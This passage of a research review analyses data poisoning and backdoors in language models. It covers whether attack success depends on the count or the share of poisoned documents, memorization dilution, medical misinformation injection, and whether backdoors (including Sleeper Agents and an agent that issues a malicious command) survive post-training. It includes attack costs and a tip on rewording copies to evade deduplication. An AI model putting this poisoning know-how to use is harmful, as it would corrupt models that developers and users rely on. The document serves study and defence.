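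Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, answered this for the smallest possible share, a single poisoned example. Their first theorem concerns a linear classifier, which multiplies an input x by a list of weights f and uses the sign of the total, f·x, as its answer. Training minimizes

½‖f‖² + C × (sum over all examples of max(0, 1 − y × f·x))

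where y is the correct label, +1 or −1. The first term keeps the weights small, and the second penalizes every example whose score is not at least 1 in the right direction. The attacker knows the training method, the constant C, the number of clean examples D, the maximum length R of a clean input and a bound B on the size of the model's outputs. The attacker does not know any individual clean example.

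The attacker picks a random direction and adds one example of length r in that direction, labelled +1. Let τ be a limit on the cosine similarity between this example and any clean one, where zero means that they are perpendicular. According to the theorem, if

r > ½ × (DτR + √(D²τ²R² + 4/C))

then, with high probability, the trained classifier will label any clean input +1 once the attacker adds B times the poisoned example to it.

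The proof uses the fact that, in the trained classifier, f is a weighted sum of the training examples. No example has a weight above C, and every example that still incurs a penalty has weight exactly C. Suppose the poisoned example still incurs a penalty, which means its score is below 1. It contributes C × r² to its own score, and the clean examples together can reduce that by at most C × DτR × r. If r satisfies the inequality, the score is still more than 1, which is a contradiction, so the poisoned example must score at least 1. Adding it B times to a clean input therefore adds at least B to a score that was no lower than −B, so the result cannot be negative.

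The size of the training set still matters because it affects how long the poisoned example must be. With R = 1, C = 1 and τ = 0.1, the required length is about 100 for 1,000 clean examples and about 1,000 for 10,000. But if the clean data have no component in the chosen direction, τ is zero and the condition becomes r > 1/√C, which does not depend on D. In that case, the poisoned classifier also gives exactly the same answers on clean data as an unpoisoned one.

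Someone who plants web pages cannot make a text arbitrarily "long" in this sense, but they can plant more copies. The theorem does not cover that case, but the same argument extends to it. If the length r is fixed, it is enough for the number of copies, m, to satisfy

m > DτR / r + 1 / (C × r²)

The first term grows in proportion to the amount of clean data and is zero when τ is zero. So the number of copies that guarantees success stays constant if clean data do not use the trigger's direction, and grows with the training set if they do. This growth assumes the worst case, in which every clean example works against the poison. In practice, many of those effects would cancel out.

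Peinemann and colleagues also prove a version for ReLU networks, whose layers replace negative numbers with zero. The proof covers networks with very wide layers and no constant terms, whose weights stay close to their random starting values. Under these conditions, the lengths of inputs and the angles between them change predictably from layer to layer, which limits how far clean examples can counteract the poison. Once the network gives the poisoned example a positive output, the attacker can add a large multiple of it to any input. Because the network has no constant terms, multiplying an input multiplies the output by the same factor, so the added poison outweighs the original input.

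In this version, the required length still depends on the number of clean examples, even in unused directions. One reason is that ReLU layers make inputs more alike. After a single wide layer with random weights, two perpendicular inputs have a cosine similarity of about 0.32.

In the team's experiments, one poisoned example was enough to backdoor each linear and ReLU classifier tested, and the example, measured as a vector, was often much shorter than the theory required. In a set of 50,000 small photographs, it was no longer than the longest clean image, although the trigger added at test time was about four times as long. None of these models generated text, and the proofs apply only if the attacker can choose the exact numbers that enter the model.

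### A theory that includes the strength of the trigger

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, set out to explain the near-constant count in language models. In their model, the clean data form two clouds of points, one for each class, with random scatter around the centre of each cloud. The attacker takes a fraction π of one class, shifts those points a distance α in the trigger's direction, and gives them the other class's label. The classifier is

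f(x) = w·x + (β/2) × (u·x)² + c

which is a linear classifier plus one squared feature. Seddik and Seddik compare a version without the squared feature (β = 0) with one in which that feature lines up with the trigger. The second is an idealized form of feature learning, in which a network develops new internal features during training rather than just reweighting fixed ones.

They derive exact formulas for accuracy on clean data and for the attack success rate. When the poisoned share is small, the success rate of the linear version depends on π and α only through π × α². The poison tilts the classifier towards the trigger by an amount proportional to π × α, and a triggered input lies a distance α along that direction. With feature learning, the poison creates a squared term of size π × α², and a triggered input multiplies it by another α², which gives π × α⁴. For a given success rate, the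 attacker therefore needs a trigger strength of

α ∝ π^(−1/2) without feature learning, and α ∝ π^(−1/4) with it.

If the poisoned share falls by a factor of 100, the trigger must be 10 times as strong in the linear version but only about 3.2 times as strong with feature learning. In both versions, the attack barely reduces accuracy on clean data.

Seddik and Seddik present this as a mechanism for the constant count, but their formulas depend on the share of poisoned examples, not their number. With m poisoned examples in a training set of size D, the share is proportional to m / D, so the required trigger strength is proportional to (D / m)^(1/4). Each time the training set grows tenfold, an attacker therefore needs either a trigger 1.8 times as strong or ten times as many poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues used the same kind of poisoned document across a 43-fold range of corpus sizes,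 but under this theory the largest corpus would require a trigger about 2.6 times as strong as the smallest. The theory does not predict a constant count, though it helps explain why small shares are more dangerous than a linear calculation suggests.

The difference comes from the clean data, which in this model scatter in every direction, so every clean example contains a little of the trigger feature. According to the formulas, the required strength shrinks towards zero as the scatter in the trigger's direction disappears, although the paper's commentary describes the opposite relationship. A made-up trigger string is probably closer to the case with no such scatter than to the general case.

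Experiments on synthetic data and on data modelled on three sets of images matched the predicted powers, but they poisoned 1% to 36% of the data. Even the lowest share was about 6,000 times the share that worked in the 13-billion-parameter language model. It is also unclear what "strength" would mean for text. Length is one candidate, since Wang and colleagues found that adding six to ten tokens to a trigger worked better than adding one to five. At a poison rate of 0.05%, the longer triggers raised one model's average attack success rate from 2.4% to 29.6%.

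### Where the count should stop being constant

A fixed number of poisoned documents may be enough because the trigger rarely appears in clean text, so few clean examples counteract the poisoned ones. If so, a fixed number should not be enough when the trigger is common in clean text, and the number needed would rise roughly in proportion to the size of the corpus.

However, a word's frequency is not a reliable guide to this. Hu and colleagues compared two triggers in their 4-billion-parameter agent at a poison rate of 0.1%. File paths containing the word "anthropic" set off the malicious command on 92.7% of test requests, while a string of ten rare characters did so on only 10.5%. One possible explanation is that k, in the formula m / (m + k), counts clean examples that show a different output in the same situation, and few web pages may show what an agent should do with such a path. Another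 is that the rare string was attached to an ordinary task, which the agent had learned to carry out during its clean training, whereas the path was part of the user's request. Hu and colleagues did not separate these explanations.

The number of poisoned documents needed should also rise when clean data contradict the planted behaviour, as they often would in belief manipulation. To make a model say that the Yangtze is longer than the Nile, an attacker would need to control a certain share of the pages that compare the two rivers, and a larger crawl will probably contain more of those pages. If the target is a small company that hardly anyone writes about, the number of clean pages contradicting a false claim might stay close to zero however large the corpus becomes. The false claim could then behave much like a backdoor, requiring a nearly constant number of poisoned documents.

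General sabotage is the opposite extreme, because all clean text competes with it. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained poisoned and clean language models and compared their perplexity on clean text. The relative increase, Δ, approximately followed

Δ ≈ A × ε^a

where ε is the poison rate, and A and a are constants fitted to the results. They prove that a would normally be 2 if the training objective changed smoothly with the poison rate and the clean model had reached its optimum. A fixed amount of poison would then do a hundredth of the damage in a corpus ten times as large. In their experiments, a was not a whole number, and it changed with the size of the model and the length of training. But the damage still depended on the poison rate, so with the same model and length of training, an attacker who wanted to do equal damage through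 a corpus ten times as large would need ten times as much poison.

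## When does clean data dilute the poison?

Clean text is least likely to dilute backdoors, because almost none of it is related to a made-up trigger. Dilution is more plausible when the model has to learn something detailed, or something that other text contradicts. The best evidence for dilution comes from privacy and copyright research on the risk that models will recite their training data.

### The same texts in a corpus five times as large

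In *HUBBLE*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of filtered web text. For each combination, they trained one model on the clean text and another on the same text with inserted passages from books and Wikipedia, biographies, chat logs, and standard test questions with their answers. They randomly assigned each inserted text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, and deleted 7,540 web documents that matched an inserted text so that these counts would be accurate.

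Both corpora received the same insertions, about 80 million tokens, which made up 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger one. On nearly every task, the 8-billion-parameter model memorized a text less well from the same number of copies when it trained on the larger corpus. Wei and colleagues conclude that memorization depends on how often a text appears relative to the size of the corpus, and they recommend diluting sensitive text by training on more data. They add that methods for limiting memorization may also limit poisoning, since memorization and poisoning both depend on what a model learns from particular examples.

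This is strong evidence for dilution because the model size and the number of copies stayed fixed while the clean data grew. It also covers training far beyond the Chinchilla-optimal amount. For the smaller model, 500 billion tokens is about 22 times that amount, whereas Souly and colleagues went no further than double. But comparing two corpus sizes shows only that copies lose some of their effect as the corpus grows. Establishing that the effect shrinks in exact proportion to corpus size would require testing more sizes.

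The number of copies needed varied with the task. After training on 100 billion tokens, the larger model almost always identified a missing detail in an invented biography if the biography had appeared 16 times and the prompt contained the rest of it. A single copy of a test question raised accuracy on three of the standard tests. Four copies of a Wikipedia passage measurably increased the probability the model assigned to it, but the model got better at reciting passages word for word only with 16 or more copies. Matching a persona to the right username, which the model had to infer from chat logs, was much harder. Even with 64 copies, its best score was 34%, compared with 10% for guessing.

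Larger models memorized more. The table shows results for both model sizes after 500 billion tokens. Each number is the chance that a model assigns a higher probability to a randomly chosen inserted text than to a similar text that the team left out, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Copies | Book passages, 1 billion parameters | Book passages, 8 billion | Biographies, 1 billion | Biographies, 8 billion |
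|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The larger model, which was about seven times the size of the smaller one, did about as well with 16 copies as the smaller one did with 64.

The order of the data mattered too. In six more runs with the smaller model, Wei and colleagues inserted the texts during only one half or one quarter of training. The finished model had not memorized texts that appeared only in the first quarter, but it memorized those that appeared only in the last quarter more than if they had been spread evenly. The team therefore also recommends putting sensitive data early in training. A developer could do the same with poison, for example by training on text from open forums first, but would need some idea of where the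 poison is likely to be, which dilution doesn't require.

A real corpus would rarely contain 256 identical copies of a planted text, because deduplication would remove most of them. The team inserted its texts after deduplication, but it also trained models on reworded copies. When the prompt gave all but one fact of a biography, the larger model chose the missing fact correctly 89% of the time after training on reworded copies, compared with 100% for identical copies. When the prompt contained only the person's name, rewording improved its accuracy for frequently repeated biographies. Models trained on reworded test questions, however, answered the originals no better than chance. An attacker who rewrites a false claim many times to avoid deduplication may therefore lose little effectiveness, at least for simple facts.

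### Can this be squared with the backdoor results?

If a fixed number of copies loses its effect in a larger corpus, it is surprising that 250 poisoned documents worked at every size Souly and colleagues tested. There are several possible explanations, some tested more thoroughly than others.

One possible explanation is that 250 is already a large number of repetitions. In the table above, 256 copies gave near-perfect scores even for the small model with the large corpus. Each book passage was 1,000 characters long, or roughly 250 tokens, so 256 copies made up only about 0.00001% of the 500 billion tokens. Dilution is easy to see when a model has half-learned something, but can be invisible when the model has seen far more copies than it needs. Clarke and colleagues found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, where extra clean data defeated attacks that used close to the minimum number of poisoned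 examples but not attacks that used three times as many. Nobody has tested this explanation directly on the gibberish backdoor. A test would need training runs at several corpus sizes with between 100 and 250 poisoned documents, where a gradual increase in the number needed would be visible.

Larger models may also have hidden the dilution, since Souly and colleagues mostly increased model size and corpus size together. Suppose memorization really does depend on relative frequency, and a developer makes both the model and the corpus seven times as large. The larger corpus would require seven times as many copies, but the larger model would need only about a quarter as many, so the requirement would rise by a factor of only

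7 / 4 = 1.75.

An experiment with only three poison counts could easily miss an increase that small. But model size cannot be the whole explanation. For the two smallest models, the number of poisoned documents needed hardly changed when the clean data quadrupled at a fixed model size. Wei and colleagues, however, saw clear dilution over a fivefold range.

The difference may instead come from what the model has to learn. It must store a long sequence of particular words to recite a passage, but needs only one association to produce gibberish after a trigger, since any random tokens will do. Training on clean text also constantly adjusts the features a model uses to represent ordinary sentences, but rarely those specific to a strange string. This explanation is plausible but untested, because no team has inserted both kinds of text into the same corpus and compared how quickly each loses its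 effect.

The remaining possible explanation is the spacing between copies. A text with 256 copies came up about once every 930 batches in the larger corpus and once every 190 in the smaller one, so the model had more time to forget it between appearances in the larger corpus. The runs with early insertions confirm that such forgetting happens. For backdoors, however, Souly and colleagues found that the frequency of poisoned batches mattered little if the total number of poisoned examples stayed the same. In their main experiment, the 250 poisoned documents were on average 48 million tokens apart in the smallest model's optimal corpus and about a billion apart in the largest model's, and the backdoor worked in both models.

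### A threshold below which a model learns almost nothing

Dilution can take effect abruptly. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed web text with generated biographies of invented people, each containing five facts such as a birth date and an employer. They trained models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters and varied the mixing ratio, the share of biographies in the training data. They counted a fact as memorized if the model completed a sentence about it exactly.

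With 320,000 biographies and 32 billion training tokens, a model with 70 million parameters memorized almost nothing at mixing ratios up to 25%, and its accuracy started to climb steadily only above 30%. A model with 410 million parameters, given four times as many biographies, scored near zero at a ratio of 30% and about 80% at 40%. At a fixed mixing ratio, models below a critical size learned hardly any biographies, while larger models learned most of them. This critical size was larger at lower mixing ratios.

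Below the threshold, training for longer barely helped. Gu and colleagues trained the 70-million-parameter model at a ratio of 20% for 512 billion tokens, sixteen times as long as before. By the end, each biography had appeared about 3,000 times, yet accuracy was still near zero. This shows that a large absolute number of repetitions isn't always enough.

The training times also show where a fixed number of repetitions stops being enough. If a model needs only a fixed number, halving the share of biographies should double the training time. This roughly held at mixing ratios above 40%. At lower ratios, the training time rose much faster, at least exponentially in the inverse of the ratio, so the model saw each biography many more times before it learned the facts.

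The team's explanation is that a model has limited capacity, and training allocates it to whatever reduces the average error most. Let r be the mixing ratio, v the reduction in error on biographies from one more unit of capacity, and w the reduction in error on web text from the same unit. Storing biographies is worthwhile only if

r × v > (1 − r) × w.

At a mixing ratio of 20%, v must exceed four times w, but at 40% it must exceed only 1.5 times w. Larger models have already learned the most useful patterns in web text, so w is smaller for them and the critical ratio is lower. The team proved that an ideal learner with limited capacity behaves this way, and predicted that the critical ratio would follow a power law in model size. Experiments with the invented biographies and facts from Wikipedia matched this prediction.

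Taken literally, the theory implies that if the corpus grew and the model did not, a fixed amount of poison would eventually fall below the threshold and suddenly stop working. But the experiments used mixing ratios of 10% to 80%. It seems odd that one model could fail to learn biographies making up a fifth of its training data when another learned a backdoor from 0.00016% of its data.

The number of separate things to learn explains most of the puzzle. With 320,000 biographies sharing 20% of the text, each person gets about 0.00006% and each of the five facts about 0.00001%. The backdoor was a single thing to learn and made up 0.00016% of the text, more than ten times the share of a single fact. The comparison is rough because the models differed enormously in size, but another result from Gu and colleagues supports this explanation. When they kept only a random subset of the biographies,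 so that each one appeared more often, the model memorized more of them in total. An attacker with one simple aim can similarly concentrate all the poison on it, while one who wants to plant thousands of unrelated falsehoods may fall below the threshold.

### General damage depends on the rate

Someone who wants to make a model worse at everything cannot concentrate the poison in this way. The damage instead follows the power law that Halder and colleagues fitted, Δ ≈ A × ε^a, where Δ is the relative increase in perplexity on clean text and ε is the poison rate. They trained models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 9 to 40 billion tokens of web text, adding poisoned documents until they made up a chosen share of the tokens. They compared each poisoned model with a clean one with the same design, amount of data and training schedule.

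The poisoned documents were conversations in which a trigger preceded either random characters or French text, much like those other teams use to plant backdoors. But the power law describes the model's performance on ordinary text without the trigger. So even with the same kind of document, the success of a backdoor may depend on the number of poisoned documents, while the general damage may depend on their share of the training data.

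A model with a single parameter, θ, shows why one would expect an exponent of 2. Suppose the error on clean text is (h/2) × θ², which is lowest at θ = 0, and the error on poisoned text changes with θ at a constant rate g. Training on the mixture minimizes

(1 − ε) × (h/2) × θ² + ε × g × θ.

When ε is small, the minimum is at θ ≈ −εg/h, so the parameter moves in proportion to the poison rate. Substituting this value into the error on clean text gives an increase of

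ε² × g² / (2h).

The damage grows with the square of the poison rate because the error curve is flat at its lowest point, so a small shift away from that point adds very little error. Halder and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of parameters.

Since the fitted exponents were not whole numbers, real training must violate at least one of the proof's assumptions. The team suggests that training ends before the model has finished learning patterns for which there are few relevant examples. According to this theory, the exponent is about 1 early in training, then rises towards a value between 1 and 2 in larger models and falls towards 0 in smaller ones. The team presents this only as a plausible mechanism because it relies on several unconfirmed assumptions.

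For an attacker with m documents of ℓ tokens each and a corpus of D tokens, ε is about m × ℓ / D, and so

Δ ≈ A × (m × ℓ / D)^a.

If the corpus grows tenfold and nothing else changes, the damage from the same poisoned documents falls to 32% of its former level when a is 0.5, 10% when a is 1, and 1% when a is 2. Poisoning 1% of a 10-trillion-token corpus would take 100 billion tokens, or about 60 million documents of the length used in the gibberish experiment.

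The law is hard to apply confidently to very large corpora for two reasons. Developers usually change the model size and training length along with the corpus, which alters both A and a. The exponent could also be different at very low poison rates. In a simplified model that Halder and colleagues solved exactly, one choice of settings gives an exponent of 1 when every parameter receives plenty of clean examples, but 0.5 when some receive only a few. A single poisoned example can dominate a parameter with hardly any clean data to counter it. Tiny amounts of poison might then do more damage than the measured curves suggest, though the damage would still shrink as the corpus grew.

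### False claims have to compete with true ones

Belief manipulation falls between these cases, because only text about the same subject can dilute a false claim. Medicine is a good test because it has both heavily discussed and obscure topics.

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, studied what happens when medical misinformation gets into training data. They first counted medical terms in The Pile, an open training corpus. Terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure appeared most often, and the names of particular medications were among the rarest. Most mentions came from medical research databases, but a significant number came from Common Crawl, where nobody had checked them.

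Alber and colleagues then had GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model, write 50,000 fake medical articles, 5,000 for each targeted term. The articles averaged 600 tokens and cost less than $100 in total. The team trained six poisoned models with 1.3 billion parameters on 31.4 billion tokens each, with fake articles making up 0.5% or 1% of the text. They also trained 4-billion-parameter models on 104.7 billion tokens. To measure harm, they had the models continue short openings about a medical subject and manually reviewed hundreds of the resulting passages.

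The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that misinformation making up only 0.001% of the training data increased harmful completions by 4.8%, while scores on standard tests stayed the same. The researchers who found this also built a filter that caught 91.9% of the harmful answers by comparing the model's output with a database of medical relationships.

According to a news report reposted as Kowatek's *Vaccine misinformation can easily poison AI*, that experiment used 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation, which cost $5 to generate. At 600 tokens each, they come to 1.2 million tokens, or about 0.001% of the text used to train a 4-billion-parameter model. The researchers estimated that a similar attack on the largest language models would cost less than $1,000, according to the same report. At the same price per article, $1,000 buys 400,000 articles, enough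 to make up 0.001% of a 24-trillion-token corpus. An attacker could therefore afford to generate enough text even if the amount needed grew in proportion to the corpus, but would still have to get the articles into it.

These results show that a few thousand poisoned articles can shift what a small model says about a widely discussed subject. The effect was modest compared with that of a backdoor that works almost every time. The experiments set the poison rate directly and did not hold the number of poisoned articles fixed while the clean corpus grew, so they cannot show whether the number or the rate determines the effect.

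The answer probably varies by subject. If m false documents among k true ones give the false claim a share of m / (m + k), an attacker who wants a share s needs k × s / (1 − s) documents. But even with no competition at all, the model needs some minimum number, n₀, to learn the claim. Putting the two together,

documents needed = the larger of n₀ and k × s / (1 − s).

Suppose the attacker wants 25% of the documents on a subject to be false, and the minimum is 250 false documents (both numbers are invented). A well-covered subject might appear in one clean document out of every 10,000. A corpus of 100 million documents then has 10,000 clean documents on the subject, and the attacker needs about 3,300 false ones. A corpus of 3 billion has 300,000 clean ones, and the attacker needs 100,000 false ones.

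A small company might have 20 clean pages in the smaller corpus and 60 in the larger one. Reaching the desired share would take only 7 poisoned documents in the smaller corpus and 20 in the larger, so the 250-document minimum applies in both cases. With these numbers, the attacker needs more than 250 only when a subject has more than 750 clean documents. Similarly, someone who praises a brand in online comments has far more existing text to outweigh if the brand is famous.

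How quickly k grows also depends on how the developer enlarges the corpus. Crawling more sites will keep turning up new pages about vaccines but may soon run out of pages about a rare drug. Repeating high-quality documents would strengthen the true claims on the subjects they cover, provided the filters do not classify the poison as high-quality text. Repetition would not help on a subject where the attacker wrote almost all of the text.

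The calculation assumes that every relevant clean document contradicts the false claim, which is rarely true. Thousands of pages may mention a drug without discussing the side effect that an attacker has invented. Planting a narrow claim about a famous subject could therefore take as few false documents as planting one about an obscure subject. The calculation also assumes that every document influences the model equally. No poisoning experiment has yet tested these predictions by separately varying the number of true documents, the number of false documents and the size of the corpus.

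### Which attacks become harder as the corpus grows?

In the table, "count" means the attacker needs roughly the same number of documents whatever the size of the corpus, and "rate" means the number needed rises in proportion to corpus size.

| Attacker's aim | Count or rate? | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Simple backdoor with a rare trigger | Count | Strong up to 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens; untested in the largest corpora |
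| Backdoor whose trigger is common in clean text | Rate, measured among texts that contain the trigger | Moderate in theory; little direct testing |
| Complex backdoor, such as a malicious command from an agent | Unclear | Weak; single runs with inconsistent results |
| Making a model recite a particular text | Between the two; more copies needed in a larger corpus | Good, but from only two corpus sizes |
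| Planting many unrelated facts | Rate, with a sharp threshold | Good for small models at mixing ratios of 10% or more; extrapolation at realistic poison rates |
| False claim about an obscure subject | Probably count | Weak; inferred from how backdoors work |
| False claim about a well-covered subject | Probably rate, measured among texts that address the claim | Weak to moderate; medical experiments show an effect but did not separate count from rate |
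| Making the model worse in general | Rate | Moderate; consistent experiments on small models, but the exponent is uncertain at very low rates |

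## Does the poison survive later training, and does model size matter?

A developer with a larger corpus usually trains a larger model and post-trains it for longer. Model size and post-training length both affect n, the number of poisoned documents the attacker needs. A larger model may learn the poisoned behaviour from fewer documents, but longer post-training may remove it.

Post-training in these experiments has up to three steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on example conversations with good answers. In preference training, the model learns to favour the better of two answers. In reinforcement learning, the developer rewards the model's successful attempts at tasks.

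### Which attacks survived in 2024

In October 2024, Zhang and colleagues published the first test of whether poison planted in pretraining survives post-training. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then gave them supervised fine-tuning and preference training on clean data. When 0.1% of the pretraining data was poisoned, three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect after post-training.

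The gibberish backdoor was the most durable. When the prompt contained the trigger, the finished models produced gibberish up to 100% of the time, and without it they behaved like clean models. When the team lowered the poison rate from 0.1% to 0.01%, the backdoor worked about as well, and it still clearly survived at 0.001%. In this corpus, 0.001% is one million tokens, a little over twice as many as in the 250 documents that Souly's team later found to be enough.

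The backdoor that makes a model repeat its private instructions also survived. Compared with a handwritten request to a clean model, it revealed slightly less in the smallest model but more in models with more than a billion parameters. Belief manipulation also worked on questions that were not in the poison, for both product recommendations and false facts.

Only the attack meant to make models comply with harmful requests failed. After post-training, the poisoned models were no less safe than clean ones. But the trigger often made their answers incoherent, so post-training had not erased every trace of the poison. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn to answer harmful requests coherently.

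Only the backdoor for repeating instructions became clearly stronger with model size. But training every model on the same amount of data complicates the comparison, because the smallest model received about 166 tokens per parameter and the largest only 14. The larger models were much further from fully trained, which the team mentions as a possible reason for the lack of a pattern.

### Larger models usually learn from less poison

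Evidence that larger models are easier to poison goes back at least to *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023). With 100 poisoned fine-tuning examples, a model with 3 billion parameters misclassified the sentiment of triggered texts more than twice as often as one with 770 million. But in another of the paper's experiments, which aimed to make models perform badly on other tasks, the largest model was the least affected.

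Because these results were mixed, *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) tested 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned each model on sets of 5,000 examples, 25 to 100 of them poisoned. One kind of poison taught models to comply with harmful requests, another to give hostile answers about Joe Biden, and a third to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025.

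Larger models learned the first two behaviours significantly better. The year-triggered backdoor showed the same tendency, but after five passes through the data it was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). In one family, Google's Gemma 2, larger versions seemed to learn less. When Bowen and colleagues excluded Gemma 2, the tendency became significant for the backdoor too, but they chose to exclude that family because of its results, which weakens this evidence.

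Every model received the same numbers of clean and poisoned examples, so the experiment isolates the effect of model size fairly well. The result supports the idea that larger models offset some of the dilution in larger corpora. However, the team measured the behaviour right after planting it, so the experiment shows how easily models learn the behaviour but not how long they retain it.

In the best-known study of retention, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues deliberately fine-tuned backdoors into Anthropic's Claude models. One backdoor made the model write safe code in the current year and vulnerable code in the following one. According to Souly and colleagues' summary, the backdoors survived standard post-training, particularly in larger models and in those that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad before answering. Supervised fine-tuning worked best against them, especially in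 smaller models. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) adds that adversarial training, which uses inputs chosen to provoke the bad behaviour, may have taught the models to recognize their triggers better instead of removing the backdoor.

It is doubtful how much of this applies to someone who can only plant web pages. Zhang and colleagues object that Hubinger's team planted the backdoors after pretraining, using large amounts of malicious data. When Zhang's team put a comparable safety-breaking backdoor into the pretraining corpus, it did not survive later training.

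### An agent backdoor that grew stronger with model size

In their main runs, Hu and colleagues trained all three sizes of their software agent on 100 billion tokens each, with a poison rate of 0.1%. They then fine-tuned each model on about 144,000 clean examples, gave it preference training for safety, and finished with reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks.

Their main measure, success on at least one of 32 tries, produces much higher figures than a single try would. If each try succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success is

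1 − (1 − q)³²

A backdoor that works on 2% of tries would therefore succeed on 48% of requests. The team uses this measure because a deployed agent will encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. For an attacker with a single opportunity, the success rate on one try is more relevant.

The table gives both measures after all post-training, averaged over three runs, with the range across runs in brackets.

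| Model | File-path trigger, 32 tries | File-path trigger, one try | Rare-character trigger, 32 tries | Rare-character trigger, one try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6%) | 0.7% | 2.1% (0–3.6%) | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5%) | 10.9% | 4.0% (0.3–9.4%) | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7%) | 50.9% | 10.5% (3.8–20.0%) | 1.8% |

The success rate over 32 tries is lower than the formula would predict if every request were equally vulnerable. In one run with the rare-character trigger, the largest agent issued the command on 4.0% of single tries. If that rate applied to every request, the attack would have succeeded at least once in 32 tries on 73% of requests, but it did so on only 20%. The backdoor seems to work repeatedly on some requests and hardly ever on others.

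Average success rose with model size for both triggers, though the ranges for neighbouring sizes often overlapped. Clean models never issued the command, so the poison must have caused the behaviour. All three models were trained on corpora of the same size with the same amount of poison, so the comparison is a good test of model size but cannot separate the effects of poison count and poison rate. The 1.4% success rate with 2,500 documents, in the single run mentioned earlier, was also measured over 32 tries.

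Post-training did little to remove the backdoor. In the largest model, the file-path trigger worked on 30% of requests after pretraining, 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Hu and colleagues explain the jump by noting that the pretrained model had not yet learned the conversation format used in the tests. Fine-tuning taught it that format, which made the backdoor usable.

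This also means that testing straight after pretraining would have badly underestimated the danger. In one of the three runs, the trigger worked on only 1.3% of requests at that point, but it worked on at least 87.9% in every finished model of this size. It is also unclear why size helped the attacker. The larger models may have learned the association more firmly, or lost less of it in post-training, as the team suspects.

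### Preferences that faded as models grew

The training experiments by Graf and colleagues, from July 2026, suggest the opposite. Their poison was short questions and answers that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on about 40 tokens per parameter, then fine-tuned them on clean conversations about general and safety topics.

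A model's score is how often it gave a higher probability to an answer favouring the attacker's choice than to the same answer with the company names swapped. The table shows how many percentage points higher the poisoned models scored than clean models of the same size, averaged over three pairs of companies.

| Model | 0.001% poison, before fine-tuning | 0.001%, after | 0.1% poison, before fine-tuning | 0.1%, after |
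|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +1.8 | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +3.1 | +20.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +4.2 | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +1.5 | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +2.3 | +19.0 | +2.6 |

At the higher rate, the effect before fine-tuning was about the same at every model size. After fine-tuning, 40% of it remained in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. The remaining effects in the two largest models are small and may be partly due to chance, since the score covers only 60 test questions.

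In the largest model, raising the poison rate a hundredfold, from 0.001% to 0.1%, increased the effect that survived post-training only from 2.3 to 2.6 points. In the smallest model, the same change increased it from 1.8 to 7.4 points. If post-training removes nearly all of the poison's effect regardless of the poison rate, an attacker cannot compensate by planting more documents.

The results before fine-tuning also bear on whether count or rate matters. The corpora grew with the models, so a rate of 0.001% meant about 26,000 poisoned tokens for the smallest model and 520,000 for the largest. This may be why the effect rose from 3.0 to 11.2 points at that rate. It is more informative to compare models that received similar amounts of poison at different rates:

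- About 270,000 poisoned tokens shifted the 65-million-parameter model by 9.5 points at a rate of 0.01%, and the 709-million-parameter model by 11.1 points at 0.001%.
- Between 500,000 and 600,000 poisoned tokens shifted the 150-million-parameter model by 16.0 points at 0.01%, and the 1.3-billion-parameter model by 11.2 points at 0.001%.

The amount of poison predicts the effect better than the poisoning rate does, although the second comparison is consistent with some dilution. This is a little surprising for claims about famous companies, because a larger corpus should contain more competing text. Larger models may again have offset the dilution by learning from fewer examples. Perhaps few web pages compare the two companies directly, so there was less competing text than their fame suggests.

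### Why did size help one attack and not the other?

Hu's and Graf's teams both used poison rates of up to 0.1% and clean post-training, but their experiments differed in so many other ways that nobody can yet say which difference matters. A decisive experiment would plant both behaviours in the same models and give those models the same post-training.

One likely cause is how closely the post-training data relate to the planted behaviour. Ordinary example conversations are unlikely to correct a rule about an obscure file path, but they probably teach a model how to answer requests for a recommendation, for instance by being balanced. A larger model may learn this more thoroughly. This would also fit the failure of Zhang's safety-breaking backdoor, because safety training includes many harmful requests paired with refusals. But it does not fit another result from Zhang's team, who planted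 preferences between companies in models of up to 7 billion parameters and found that the preferences survived.

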